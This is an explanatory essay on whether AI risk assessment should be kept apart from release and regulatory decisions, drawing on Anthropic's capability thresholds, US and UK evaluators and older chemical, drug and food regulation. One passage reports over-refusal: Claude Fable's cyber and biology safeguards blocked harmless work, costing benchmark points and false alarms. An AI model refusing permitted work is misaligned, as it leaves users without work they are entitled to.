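# Separating AI risk assessment from deployment and regulatory decisions

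## Assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it

Risk assessment means estimating what harm something could cause, how likely and severe that harm is, and how uncertain the estimate is. Risk management means choosing what to do about the risk, weighing it against benefits, costs and other concerns. Regulators of chemicals, drugs and food have argued for decades over whether the same body should do both jobs. The argument now extends to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Here, the assessor is whoever estimates how dangerous a new model is, and the decider is whoever chooses whether to release it or what rules should apply to it. The decider can be a company's executives or a public authority.

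### Inside one release decision

On 9 November 2026, the AI developer Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and anyone can use it. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations have to apply for it through programmes for cybersecurity and life-science work.

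Before the release, Anthropic had to estimate, among other things, how far the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It uses two thresholds, which are stated levels of capability or risk that trigger a safeguard, a restriction or a halt. In the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for version 5.1, Anthropic describes a CB-1 model as one that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2, like 5.1, falls short of CB-2.

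The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants worked with the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Anthropic's earlier Opus 5.5. However, no submission to date has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to mistake minor variations on existing work for new ideas.

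All of this is estimation, and it leaves the decision open. Anthropic could have responded to the same findings by limiting the model to vetted customers, or by dropping the safeguards for everyone. That choice depends on things that no exercise with phage experts can measure, such as how much the model benefits ordinary users and how many harmless requests the company is willing to refuse to stop a harmful one.

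Those refusals also affect harmless work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) points to Anthropic's benchmark table for version 5.1, where Fable trails Mythos by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The cyber safeguards caused the loss, on tasks that had nothing to do with cyberattacks. Biology users had a similar complaint. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still blocking work, such as virology and toxicology, that could be used for both good and harm. A company can make a choice like that without learning anything new about what its model can do.

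A developer can widen access to a capability even as its estimate of the danger rises. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its first Mythos-class model only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. In the launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic recalls that it hoped to open that level of capability to all users once its safeguards were strong enough to prevent misuse reliably. By June, better safeguards had allowed it to do so, even though the estimated danger had risen slightly. Anthropic's June system card rates Mythos 5 as the most capable model the company had evaluated on cyber tasks.

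An assessor's uncertainty is part of the finding, but how to act on that uncertainty is a separate decision. The June card describes the CB-2 judgement as much less clear than for previous models, and adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A more cautious company might have treated the model as CB-2 until it had better evidence.

Every such choice depends on a level of acceptable risk, which is the level the decider is willing to allow. Tests cannot determine that level, because it reflects what people value. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026) summarises a February 2026 panel at which the Japanese legal scholar Hiroki Hibuka gave the example of self-driving cars. Engineers can estimate how many people the cars will kill, but he argued that a society should decide through democratic debate how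 many deaths to tolerate.

In practice, estimating a risk is easily confused with choosing how much risk to accept. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but he asks what higher number would have reached it and criticizes the general procedure: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." If nobody has specified in advance which results would amount to replacing a rare expert, whoever announces that a model falls short is both interpreting the evidence and deciding how much risk to tolerate, and an outsider who disagrees cannot tell which of the two to dispute.

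### How far apart the two jobs can stand

Separating risk assessment from decisions about what to do can mean anything from carefully distinguishing the two in writing to founding a new agency, and people who argue about separation often mean different things by it.

Conceptual separation, the mildest form, keeps findings about risk distinct from choices about action in the written record, even when the same people make both. A committee of the US National Academies recommended this to the country's health regulators in 1983, but advised against moving risk assessment to a separate organisation.

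Functional separation means that one person or unit assesses a risk and another decides what to do about it, though both may belong to the same organisation. In a bank, for instance, analysts estimate how likely a borrower is to default, and a credit committee decides whether to lend.

Under institutional separation, one organisation assesses a risk and another decides what to do about it. For example, when the US government buys cloud computing under its FedRAMP programme, outside assessors examine a service's security and a federal agency decides whether to authorise the service.

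The opposite arrangement is integration, in which one unit both assesses the risk and prepares the decision. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration comes close to this at the level of a whole agency, because it crash-tests cars, analyses the effects on the dummies, and sets the safety standards.

Assessment and decision can be kept conceptually separate even when the same official does both, for example by writing an honest estimate on one page and a recommendation on the next. Creating a new organisation doesn't guarantee this separation, since an outside assessor can present a view about acceptable risk as if it were a measurement. In one sentence of the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic admits some uncertainty about its CB-2 judgement and announces that it is deploying Fable 5.1 with biological safeguards it had used before, so readers have to separate the finding from the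 decision themselves.

### Independent of whom?

Calls for "independent" assessment are also ambiguous. They can mean independence from the developer that wants to release a model or from the public authority that makes the rules. An assessor can be independent of one but not the other.

The argument for separating risk assessment from AI developers is familiar. Before the UK founded its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2023, only the AI companies could test new models for dangers such as help with bioweapons. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) observes that those companies had a market incentive to press ahead whatever the tests found. Separating assessment from government gets less attention, perhaps because people who distrust companies tend to look to government for a remedy. But a government may also want a particular result, because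 it is trying to attract investment, is competing with a rival power, or has already promised the public that a technology is safe.

The American government's testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, so it is separate from developers but not from the government. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, November 2026), an Associated Press story, cited two former officials who said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Others see an advantage, since closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The critics' worry suggests that the two kinds of separation are linked, because an assessor that answers to a government that favours developers may end up serving those developers.

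Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, raises the same problem more sharply. It sets up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and asks developers whose models meet the classified threshold to give the government access for up to 30 days before the first release to trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and makes the final determination under it. The NSA has no stake in selling the model, so it has the independence that a company's own safety team lacks. But nobody outside government checks its work, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this concentration of authority weakens the credibility of the whole framework.

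The Federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors and leaving the final decision with the agencies, as in FedRAMP. These centres take no funding from the developers whose models they would assess, but they work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. The proposal would usefully add a second group of experts, but it would do less to make the assessor independent of the decision-maker, because both would get their funding from the same department.

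A developer's internal safety team has the reverse problem. Politicians have little direct influence over what it writes, but its employer wants to release the product. Evaluators that belong to neither side seem to avoid both problems, but they still need someone to give them access to the model. Even a government can depend on the companies' goodwill for this. TIME reports that British officials requested the weights of the leading models (the underlying neural networks) and dropped the request when the companies balked. The officials decided that good relations with the companies mattered more than a fight that might end their access altogether. An organisation chart is therefore only a first check on independence, and a designer also has to ask what the assessor would lose by reporting an unwelcome finding.

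### Who assesses and who decides now

At the end of 2026 the jobs fall roughly as follows.

- Developers' internal teams assess their own models, and their executives decide whether to release them.
- Outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, assess models with the developer's consent, sometimes through embedded assessment (work inside the company with employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents), and leave the decision to the developer.
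- The UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models before and after release, while ministers decide on policy and developers decide on release.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), evaluates models under voluntary agreements, and developers decide what to do with the results.
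- The EU AI Office belongs to the European Commission, which under the EU's AI Act can both evaluate general-purpose models and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one.
- The International AI Safety Report gathers evidence from a large group of experts without recommending policy, and leaves governments to decide what to do with it.

The American entry is the least stable. In May the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By November the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.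 The US government's separate tests of hacking ability are also voluntary. Rozen (2026) asked about them in August for *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, and the White House did not immediately say how it would report the results or which metrics it would use.

The International AI Safety Report assesses the state of the science and does not approve particular models. Its co-lead writer Stephen Clare told the February panel that it aims to be something like the reports of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. More than 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations back the report, but none of them has to act on it.

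Governments sometimes take the release decision away from a developer. *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, from the software company Bike4Mind's archive of system cards, records that Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive. Fable 5 returned in July. According to paddo, the weights were the same, and Anthropic had added a classifier that passed the hardest tasks to an older model. In this case the US government made the decision through trade law, and none of the assessment bodies listed above controlled the outcome.

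That was an exception. Outside the EU, most public assessors have no part in the release decision because no law gives them one. This is very different from the separation in food and drug regulation, because the developer need not wait for the assessor's finding or respond to it. METR recently estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. It was still up to Anthropic to decide whether it had crossed the relevant threshold in its own safety policy, called Autonomy Threat Model 2. Anthropic decided that it had not. Mowshowitz, who had accepted the biology judgement, thought this one was wrong.

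## What American regulators' experience showed by 1983

At the start of the 1980s, the US Congress wanted to know whether the agencies that regulate dangerous chemicals should stop assessing the risks themselves. It ordered a study from the National Research Council, the arm of the National Academies that advises the government. The Council appointed 14 people from universities, industry, government and a trade union, who worked from October 1981 to January 1983. Their report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, was published in 1983.

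The committee concentrated on the four agencies that had drawn most of the complaints. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated pollution and pesticides, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated food and medicines, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulated workplace hazards, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission regulated household goods. Their decisions on substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde had led to bitter disputes, and Congress had stepped in to keep saccharin on the market. Part of the trouble was that researchers knew little about which substances cause cancer. They had firmly linked fewer than 30 agents to cancer in humans, while some 1,500 substances had reportedly caused cancer in animals. They had tested only about 7,000 of the more than 5 million known substances.

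### The proposals for a central science panel

Critics suspected that agencies first decided whether to ban a chemical, then overstated or understated its danger to support the decision. The National Academies committee's chapter *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment* also lists complaints that agencies could not attract good scientists, that they reached inconsistent conclusions about the same chemical, and that companies had to argue the same scientific questions repeatedly.

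The reformers wanted someone other than the regulators to assess the scientific evidence. In 1975, Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a science court, in which scientists on each side of a dispute would cross-examine each other before a panel of impartial scientists. The panel would rule on the evidence but give no advice on policy. In 1978, the White House science office recommended that agencies separate assessing cancer risks from choosing a response, either internally or by using an outside body. Two detailed plans followed. One came in 1979 from the American Industrial Health Council, an industry group. The other was H.R. 638, a bill to create a National Science Council, which Representative William Wampler first introduced in February 1980.

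| | H.R. 638 | Industry council's science panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 15 full-time scientists, two-year terms | 15 part-time scientists, three-year terms |
| Who could refer a question | Any party to the case | Any party could ask, but only an agency or Congress could compel a review |
| Proceedings covered | Formal adjudications | Any proceeding with a risk assessment in dispute, including rule-making |
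| Procedure | Formal hearing with all parties | Written evidence and arguments |
| Deadline | 90 days | None |
| Force of the findings | Binding on the agency | Advisory, but presumed valid unless rebutted |

H.R. 638 would have let a company or a campaign group take a scientific question away from the agency in the middle of a case, and the agency would have had to accept the answer. But agencies mostly regulated hazardous substances through general rules, which the bill did not cover. The industry panel would have applied to more decisions but had less power over each one, because an agency could still reject the panel's finding if it could rebut it.

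Congress made a smaller change in 1981, before the committee had finished. It required the Consumer Product Safety Commission to consult seven outside scientists before regulating a product suspected of causing cancer, birth defects or gene mutations. The scientists have 120 days to report, and the Commission must consider their findings but apparently need not follow them. The first panel, on asbestos, had only just convened when the committee was writing, so there were no results to judge.

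### Four arrangements

The committee compared four models: integration, functional separation inside an agency, institutional separation outside it, and review by independent scientists. An agency can combine independent review with any of the other three.

In practice, panels did not fit these models neatly. Some panels meant to review an agency's draft suggested findings of their own. A panel meant to do the assessment itself could rely so heavily on staff drafts that it was in effect reviewing them.

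### Workplace hazards and the two departments

The longest trial of institutional separation took place in workplace safety. A 1970 law created OSHA, in the Department of Labor, to set standards. It also created the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), in the health department, to do research and recommend standards. NIOSH's "criteria documents" described the health effects of each hazard, but they also discussed engineering controls and proposed a standard, so NIOSH was never purely a risk assessor.

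Congress meant NIOSH and OSHA to work closely together. By May 1982, NIOSH had sent OSHA documents on nearly 100 substances and subjects, but few of them led to standards. The National Academies chapter attributes this to the difficulty of coordinating two organisations that were in different places and answered to different departments. Before 1976, NIOSH chose topics based on how serious a hazard seemed and how many workers it affected. OSHA had little say, and set its own agenda in response to union petitions and sudden discoveries of new hazards. NIOSH could therefore spend months on a chemical that OSHA had no plans to regulate.

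A court directed OSHA to review for itself all the studies behind a proposed standard, so it could not rely on NIOSH's reading of the evidence alone. As OSHA hired more health scientists, it began to do its own assessments, and from 1976 the two bodies partly duplicated each other's work. Designers of a separate assessor should expect the same pressure toward duplication, because a decision-maker who has to defend a decision in court needs to understand the science behind it.

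In ten years, OSHA completed standards for 23 substances or processes, 14 of them in a single rule-making. It proposed but never completed standards for eight more substances. Separation cannot be the only cause of this slow pace, since the ten years include both the period when OSHA relied on NIOSH and the period when it did the work itself.

Integration at OSHA had problems of its own. For carcinogens, OSHA tried to have one office assess the risk and another draft the standard, but it was so short of staff that the same people did both. Outsiders first saw the assessment in the preamble to the proposed standard, and OSHA often changed it substantially in response to their criticism. The committee thought this was a poor substitute for independent review beforehand.

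### Assessors inside the agency

FDA's Bureau of Foods was also responsible for both assessing risks and preparing regulations. In 1981, it evaluated 65 food additives, two colour additives and about 45 petitions on animal drugs. Its Cancer Assessment Committee, a group of 12 FDA employees, made the final judgement on whether a substance was a carcinogen, usually without a formal written assessment.

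The Bureau gave the reformers one of their best examples of what critics of integration feared. In 1979, FDA announced that it was considering action against nitrite, a food preservative, before the Bureau's scientists had had a chance to evaluate the critical toxicity data or send them to an independent panel.

The same Bureau handled a green colour additive much better, and did so without moving anyone to another organisation. It asked an outside board of scientists only how strong the evidence of cancer was. The board examined the pathology slides for itself and found the evidence inconclusive. Before the Bureau concluded that the additive was unlikely to cause cancer in humans, its staff estimated how large the risk would be if that conclusion were wrong.

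EPA went further and gave its assessors their own office. Its Carcinogen Assessment Group, created in 1976, sat in the research division, away from the daily pressures of the offices that wrote regulations. By October 1982, the Group had assessed about 150 chemicals. It had 11 full-time professionals, nine with doctorates, and had lost only one staff member since it began. But the regulatory offices did not have to use the Group, and the Office of Toxic Substances generally did its own assessments, partly because the Group took so long.

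Separating the Group from regulators did not settle which questions were scientific and which were matters of policy. In 1980, an EPA review panel, the Subcommittee on Airborne Carcinogens, criticised six sets of the Group's documents. Among other things, members questioned whether an increase in liver tumours in mice was enough to call a chemical a carcinogen, and whether the Group should always use the same model to estimate risks at low doses. They thought they were raising scientific objections, but EPA's staff replied that the agency had already settled these points by choosing to be cautious. The Group had not put its current guidelines together in one public document, so the reviewers were probably unaware of many of the rules it was following.

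### Panels of outside scientists

In 1966, FDA asked the National Research Council to review the effectiveness of prescription drugs approved before 1962. Some 30 panels of six to eight outside experts met in private and sent back ratings, often with only a paragraph or two of explanation. FDA usually accepted the ratings, and manufacturers mostly went along, but it is now hard to reconstruct the panels' criteria.

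FDA set up 17 panels of its own in 1972 to review over-the-counter drugs, and required them to meet in public and document their reasoning. They met 522 times in nine years and reviewed 722 active ingredients, and some of their reports ran to well over 1,000 pages. The antacid panel finished in less than a year, while others took several. No manufacturer overturned a panel's judgement that FDA's drug bureau had accepted, and most companies voluntarily gave up the doubtful ingredients.

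That record is good evidence for open, documented assessment, but it provides less evidence about independence from the agency. FDA staff gathered the information for the over-the-counter panels and often did much of the drafting, whereas the earlier panels had worked without FDA staff. The committee also pointed out that the panels had rarely threatened a major product, and it expected companies to resist harder if they did.

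FDA also created the closest thing to a science court, the public board of inquiry, in which three independent scientists hear evidence and give a preliminary decision. By 1983, it had used the procedure only once, for the sweetener aspartame. The parties argued at length over the board's membership, objectivity and procedures, and the process took over a year. The board concluded that FDA should not approve aspartame, but the Commissioner rejected that conclusion, questioned the board's scientific reasoning and corrected its reading of the law. Part of the difficulty was that deciding whether FDA should approve the sweetener required the board to interpret a legal standard as well as the evidence.

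A panel on formaldehyde was quicker. The Consumer Product Safety Commission asked for it in April 1980, and 16 government scientists, including some from EPA, FDA and OSHA, reviewed the cancer evidence for all four agencies. They met three times and finished in six or seven months. They found that formaldehyde causes cancer in animals that inhale it, and many other scientists agreed. The Commission then banned formaldehyde foam insulation, partly because of the panel's report, but the other three agencies did not act.

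The regulators' different decisions on formaldehyde do not mean that the panel failed. Exposure in factories differs from exposure in homes, each agency worked under its own law, and a presidential election had changed regulatory policy at EPA and OSHA. Reformers who hoped that a single assessment would make regulators act alike expected too much.

The committee was most impressed by EPA's Scientific Advisory Panel, which reviewed the agency's pesticide assessments but did not write its own. Congress created the panel in 1975, and the EPA Administrator chose its seven members from 12 people nominated by two outside science bodies. It met in public about once a month. The panel agreed with most of EPA's assessments, which disappointed some of the agency's critics but made EPA's decisions harder to challenge. When EPA planned a hearing on the herbicide 2,4,5-T, the panel declined to support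 it and asked for more data first, but EPA went ahead anyway. Even this panel did not limit itself to science, because the law also required it to review EPA's proposed actions, and it routinely commented on them.

### Why the committee advised against a separate organisation

The committee first looked for a connection between agencies' administrative structure and the quality of their work, but could not find one. Agencies had done good and bad work under different arrangements, and according to the National Academies summary of the report, there was "no clear advantage of one administrative structure over another".

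The committee then argued that the reformers had misdiagnosed the problem. Assessments were weak mainly because the data were sparse, and a new organisation would have the same data. The committee also suspected that many critics disliked the regulations themselves and assumed, without good reason, that reorganisation would produce ones they preferred.

Separation also had drawbacks, which the committee expected to grow as the two jobs moved further apart. Assessors need to know which controls a regulator is considering, because they have to estimate how much exposure would remain under each one. They also need to tell the regulator how good the evidence is and how much the result depends on their assumptions. An outside body may work on the wrong chemicals or report too late, as NIOSH's history suggested. The agency would still need its own scientists to interpret the outside assessments.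 The committee worried that these scientists would lose their skills if others always did the assessing, though it admitted that it had not observed this.

Reformers wanted separation to take policy out of the science, but the committee thought that some policy choices were part of risk assessment itself. The National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, an earlier chapter of the report, illustrates this with low doses. The largest animal study on record used 24,000 animals and was designed only to find the dose that raises the incidence of tumours by 1%. Regulators often worry about much smaller risks, down to 1 in 100,000, so assessors have to extend a curve far below the tested doses. Several curves fit the same data about equally well but diverge widely at low doses. Biology can rule out some of them, but choosing among the rest depends partly on how cautious the assessor wants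 to be.

A separate organisation would have to make that choice too. The committee concluded that reorganisation would only move this kind of policy to a new body, which would have to answer for it politically. This is the most durable part of its argument because it does not depend on how well any particular agency performed.

There is still a case for separation. The committee distinguished general choices about caution, which apply to every similar chemical, from the economic and political considerations in a single decision. A separate assessor would still have to make the general choices, but the committee conceded that separation might better protect it from an official who wants a particular answer about one chemical, such as nitrite.

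### What it recommended instead

The committee's first recommendation was to keep risk assessment conceptually separate from regulatory decisions. The other recommendations were largely ways to maintain this separation in practice, including uniform guidelines for the assumptions assessors make when they lack data.

The committee wanted agencies to publish a detailed written assessment before any significant decision, one that distinguishes its scientific basis from its policy basis and describes the gaps in the evidence. This included important decisions not to regulate, since leaving a chemical unregulated can also cause harm. Requiring an agency to explain each step in writing makes it harder for a preference about the outcome to affect the assessment unnoticed.

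Independent scientists should then review the assessment. They could not work for the agency or judge a substance in which they or their employers had a substantial interest. They would have access to all the agency's data, and their written evaluation would be public. The committee wanted the review to come before the agency announced its plans, because by the time of the announcement the agency has in practice decided whether to act. The agency could reject the reviewers' advice but would have to show that it had considered it properly.

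The committee declined to recommend any particular institutional arrangement, including having assessors and deciders always share an office. The committee ruled out only moving risk assessment to an organisation completely separate from the regulators, as H.R. 638 and the industry council had proposed. People often misremember the report as a call to put assessors and deciders in separate institutions. D. Warner North, who had sat on the committee, tried to correct the record at a later workshop. According to the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), he pointed out that the report had "advocated conceptual distinction, not separation", and added that practice had arguably gone too far in keeping the two apart.

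### How much the evidence can bear

The committee had about ten examples, mostly from the 1970s, and they differed in so many ways that it could not isolate the effect of organisational structure. FDA's drug panels and NIOSH, for example, differed in their laws, staff and subjects as well as in their structure. The committee also decided not to study other countries because it thought their political institutions were too different.

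There was also no agreed way to measure the quality of an assessment. The committee often judged an assessment by whether scientists, companies and the public had accepted it, but people can accept an assessment because it threatens nobody. The committee otherwise relied on a limited literature, conversations with experienced people and, above all, its members' own knowledge. In the preface, the chairman, Reuel Stallones, called the members' judgements "necessarily subjective" and said the members had become disinclined towards sweeping changes.

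The study's sponsors and hosts also had interests in the question. FDA, one of the four agencies under review, paid for the study under its contract with the Academy. The National Research Council's committees were among the cases, and the industry council wanted to place its panel under the Academy. These interests don't show that the committee was biased, and its chapter openly describes the Council's failings, but they matter to a reader who wants independent evidence.

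The committee's failure to find a benefit from separation inside government is also weak evidence about separating risk assessment from an AI developer. FDA and EPA may have leaned towards or away from regulation, but they did not sell the products they assessed, whereas a developer earns money from the model that its safety team is assessing.

Finally, a survey of this kind was more likely to find the drawbacks of separation than its benefits. Anyone can count the criteria documents that never became standards, or the months that the aspartame board took. It is much harder to tell when an official has pressured an assessor, particularly if the agency never wrote the assessment down.

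## What separated and integrated agencies have shown since

Britain's handling of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) is an unusually well-documented case of pressure on assessors, because a public inquiry later examined the government's files and took evidence from more than 600 witnesses. The crisis led the EU to create a food safety assessor with no decision-making power. Other governments have kept assessment and decision-making together, or have later given an assessor the power to decide, so there are now more varied cases to study than the National Research Council had in 1983.

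### Mad cow disease and the EU's assessor

British officials acknowledged the first cases of BSE in November 1986. The disease destroys the brains of cattle, and it spread through feed made partly from the remains of other animals. Nobody knew whether people could catch it. The agriculture ministry had to both protect the public from unsafe food and promote the interests of farmers and the food industry. As van Zwanenberg and Millstone recount in *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*, the ministry's chief vet warned early on that publicity might lead to "hysterical demands" for drastic action and damage exports. The ministry told its scientists to keep the disease confidential, and did not inform the government's chief medical officer until March 1988. By the middle of that year, about 1,200 cases had been recorded, and most of those cattle had gone into human food.

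Appointing outside scientists helped less than one might expect, because they trimmed their advice to what they thought the ministry would accept. At its first meeting, in June 1988, a committee under Richard Southwood insisted that farmers stop sending visibly sick cattle into the food chain. It did not recommend banning the brains of apparently healthy cattle from food, although some of these animals were infected too. "We felt it was a no-goer," Southwood later explained, since the ministry already thought the committee's proposals revolutionary.

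In 1990, a successor committee wrote in a draft paper on the safety of beef that no scientist could give an absolute guarantee. Officials in two departments suggested amendments, and one of them later assured ministers that the "most potentially inflammatory" passages had gone. That June, the agriculture minister told Parliament that there was "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe". The policy collapsed in March 1996, when the committee concluded that BSE was the most probable cause of a new, fatal brain disease in people.

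The gap between advisers and officials also caused harm. Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* describes how committee members watched a slaughterhouse demonstration and concluded that workers could easily remove the spinal cord cleanly. They advised that no further action was needed. Ministry officials knew that some contamination remained, and took the advice to mean that it was harmless.

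BSE is stronger evidence for separating regulation from the promotion of an industry than for separating risk assessment from decisions about those risks. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone mainly call for taking regulation away from the department that promotes the industry. They suggest, more tentatively, that separating scientific advisers from regulators might also have encouraged more open discussion. They report that governments that combined promotion with consumer protection, such as Ireland's, generally took fewer precautions than those that divided them, such as Austria's. The inquiry, however, concluded that the ministry had no policy of favouring producers over consumers, which van Zwanenberg and Millstone find hard to reconcile with the evidence. In AI, the nearest equivalent of the ministry is a developer that assesses a model it hopes to sell.

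The EU nevertheless chose to separate assessment from decisions as well. In January 2000, after BSE and a second scare over dioxins in food, the European Commission's *White Paper on Food Safety* (2000) proposed an independent authority that would assess risks and tell the public about them, while the EU's political institutions went on making the rules. The Commission gave three reasons for withholding regulatory power:

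- Handing decisions to an independent authority could dilute democratic accountability, because legislation involves judgements about what society wants as well as about science.
- The Commission wanted to keep regulation and inspection together, so that it could act on what its inspectors found.
- The EU's treaties did not allow an independent authority with regulatory powers, and governments would have had to amend them.

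Only the accountability argument transfers easily to other settings. The treaty problem was specific to the EU, and the Commission left open the possibility of giving the authority more powers once it had proved itself. The existing scientific committees were also overworked, so the new body was partly meant to add staff. The British government supported the plan but, according to *European Food Authority* (2000), worried that it did too little to connect assessment with decisions and public communication.

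The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) began work in 2002. Deluyker (2017), who had just retired as its scientific adviser, estimates in *Is scientific assessment a scientific discipline?* that it delivers about 500 scientific opinions a year, and concludes that it has largely fulfilled its mission. This is an insider's judgment, though he openly acknowledges limits to EFSA's independence. Its experts may have no stake in a product, but the company seeking approval for it pays for the safety studies they read. Deluyker argues that critics should examine the questions, data and methods behind an opinion as well as the experts' interests.

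### What the Codex rule asks for

The international rule on separating risk assessment from risk management comes from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food standards under two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization. Its *Working Principles for Risk Analysis* call for a "functional separation" of the two in the commission's own work, to protect the scientific integrity of assessments, prevent confusion over who does what and reduce conflicts of interest. The version for national governments, *Working Principles for Risk Analysis for Food Safety for Application by Governments* (2007), calls for separation only "to the degree practicable". Neither version requires separate organisations, and both describe interaction between assessors and risk managers as essential.

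Under both versions, deciders set the assessment policy before an assessment starts, after consulting the assessors and other interested parties. This policy is a set of written guidelines for the choices and judgements that assessors will have to make. Deciders should also give the assessors as clear a mandate as possible and, where necessary, ask them how the risk would change under each option being considered.

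The assessors then report their estimate, along with its uncertainties, the assumptions behind it and any minority opinions. The deciders are responsible for choosing what to do given that uncertainty. Codex therefore lets deciders influence an assessment a good deal, as long as they do so openly and before anyone knows the result. British officials did the reverse when they edited their advisers' draft after reading it.

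### What European assessors and managers report

There has been little research on how risk assessors and risk managers work together in practice. The best recent evidence is *Mapping Interactions Within EU Food and Feed Risk Analysis* (Menning, Dendler and colleagues, 2026), a survey of food-risk professionals conducted between July and October 2022. The final sample was 95 people from at least 23 countries, with an average of 14 years' experience. Of these, 55 only assessed risks, 31 only managed them and nine did both. The managers were public officials, not people from food companies.

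The researchers asked each person about the most recent case they had worked on, and classified the answers on ten aspects of the working relationship, such as trust, shared resources and decision-making. "Cooperation" meant the two sides worked independently and talked when they needed to. "Coordination" meant formal procedures, often run by a go-between, and "collaboration" meant joint work towards a common goal. Cooperation made up 57% of the total score, collaboration 26% and coordination 17%.

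Assessors and managers described their dealings with each other differently. Cooperation made up 65% of assessors' answers and collaboration 20%, compared with 42% and 36% of managers' answers. The two groups differed most on autonomy.

| How the last case ran | Assessors (54) | Managers (29) |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment fully autonomous | 72% | 24% |
| Assessors and managers worked jointly | 11% | 24% |
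| Someone in the respondent's organisation coordinated it | 9% | 35% |
| Someone in another organisation coordinated it | 4% | 7% |
| Other | 4% | 10% |

Menning and colleagues suggest that the answers reflect what society expects of each group. Society expects assessors to be independent, and assessors may see their work that way. Among the assessors who did not communicate frequently with managers, 35% said they were protecting the assessment's independence.

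Some of the gap may also come from differences in the cases rather than in how people saw them. The survey did not pair assessors with managers on the same cases. Rapid assessments made up 38% of the managers' cases but 22% of the assessors', and people collaborated more on rapid assessments than on routine ones. A survey of both sides of the same cases would be needed to tell how much the cases matter.

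Respondents also rated the effectiveness and efficiency of the last case from 1 to 5, and the average of the two ratings served as the measure of quality. Cooperation had a weak positive correlation with quality (0.24), coordination had a weak negative one (−0.25), and collaboration had almost none (0.08). Quality ratings did not differ significantly among three groups of respondents sorted by their dominant way of working.

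A further analysis of 86 respondents tested each aspect of the relationship separately and found one significant effect. People who communicated openly and frequently with the other side were more likely to give their case the highest rating than people who exchanged information through formal procedures. This is plausible and consistent with the slaughterhouse misunderstanding, but the statistical evidence is weak. The analysis estimated 40 effects, and at the usual 5% level about two would look significant by chance even if none were real.

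Menning and colleagues took the lack of difference between the groups as a sign that several arrangements can work equally well. They recommend light cooperation by default, with closer involvement only when a case calls for it and someone has documented why. The advice is sensible, but the survey cannot show that the arrangements work equally well. The groups had only 22 to 35 members each, and fewer than 5% of respondents gave a poor rating, which left little variation to explain.

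Respondents were also rating their own work, and neither question asked whether the assessment was correct or whether anyone had pressured the assessors. A manager who got a convenient answer quickly could honestly have called the process effective and efficient. Invitations went out through agency networks, so nobody knows how many people received one or how those who replied differ from the rest. EFSA, itself a separate assessor, funded the research. Nearly everyone in the sample worked in a system that already separates assessment from decision-making, so the survey provides evidence about how to manage that separation but very little about whether to have it.

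### Japan's answer below 100 millisieverts

Japan's Food Safety Commission assesses food risks, while other authorities make the rules. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, the commission had to assess radioactive substances in food. That October, it concluded that an extra dose of more than about 100 millisieverts (a measure of radiation exposure), accumulated over time, could increase the risk to health, and that the effect of smaller doses "cannot be assessed".

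Both the officials who had to set limits and people worried about their food wanted to know about doses well below 100 millisieverts. *Discussion on the boundary of risk assessment and risk management* (Kanno, 2015) quotes a public commenter who dismissed the report as "merely a data trove" and added that the commission had not estimated how fast the risk rises above 100 millisieverts either. The health ministry still had to choose a limit, and from April 2012 it based its food rules on a dose of 1 millisievert a year.

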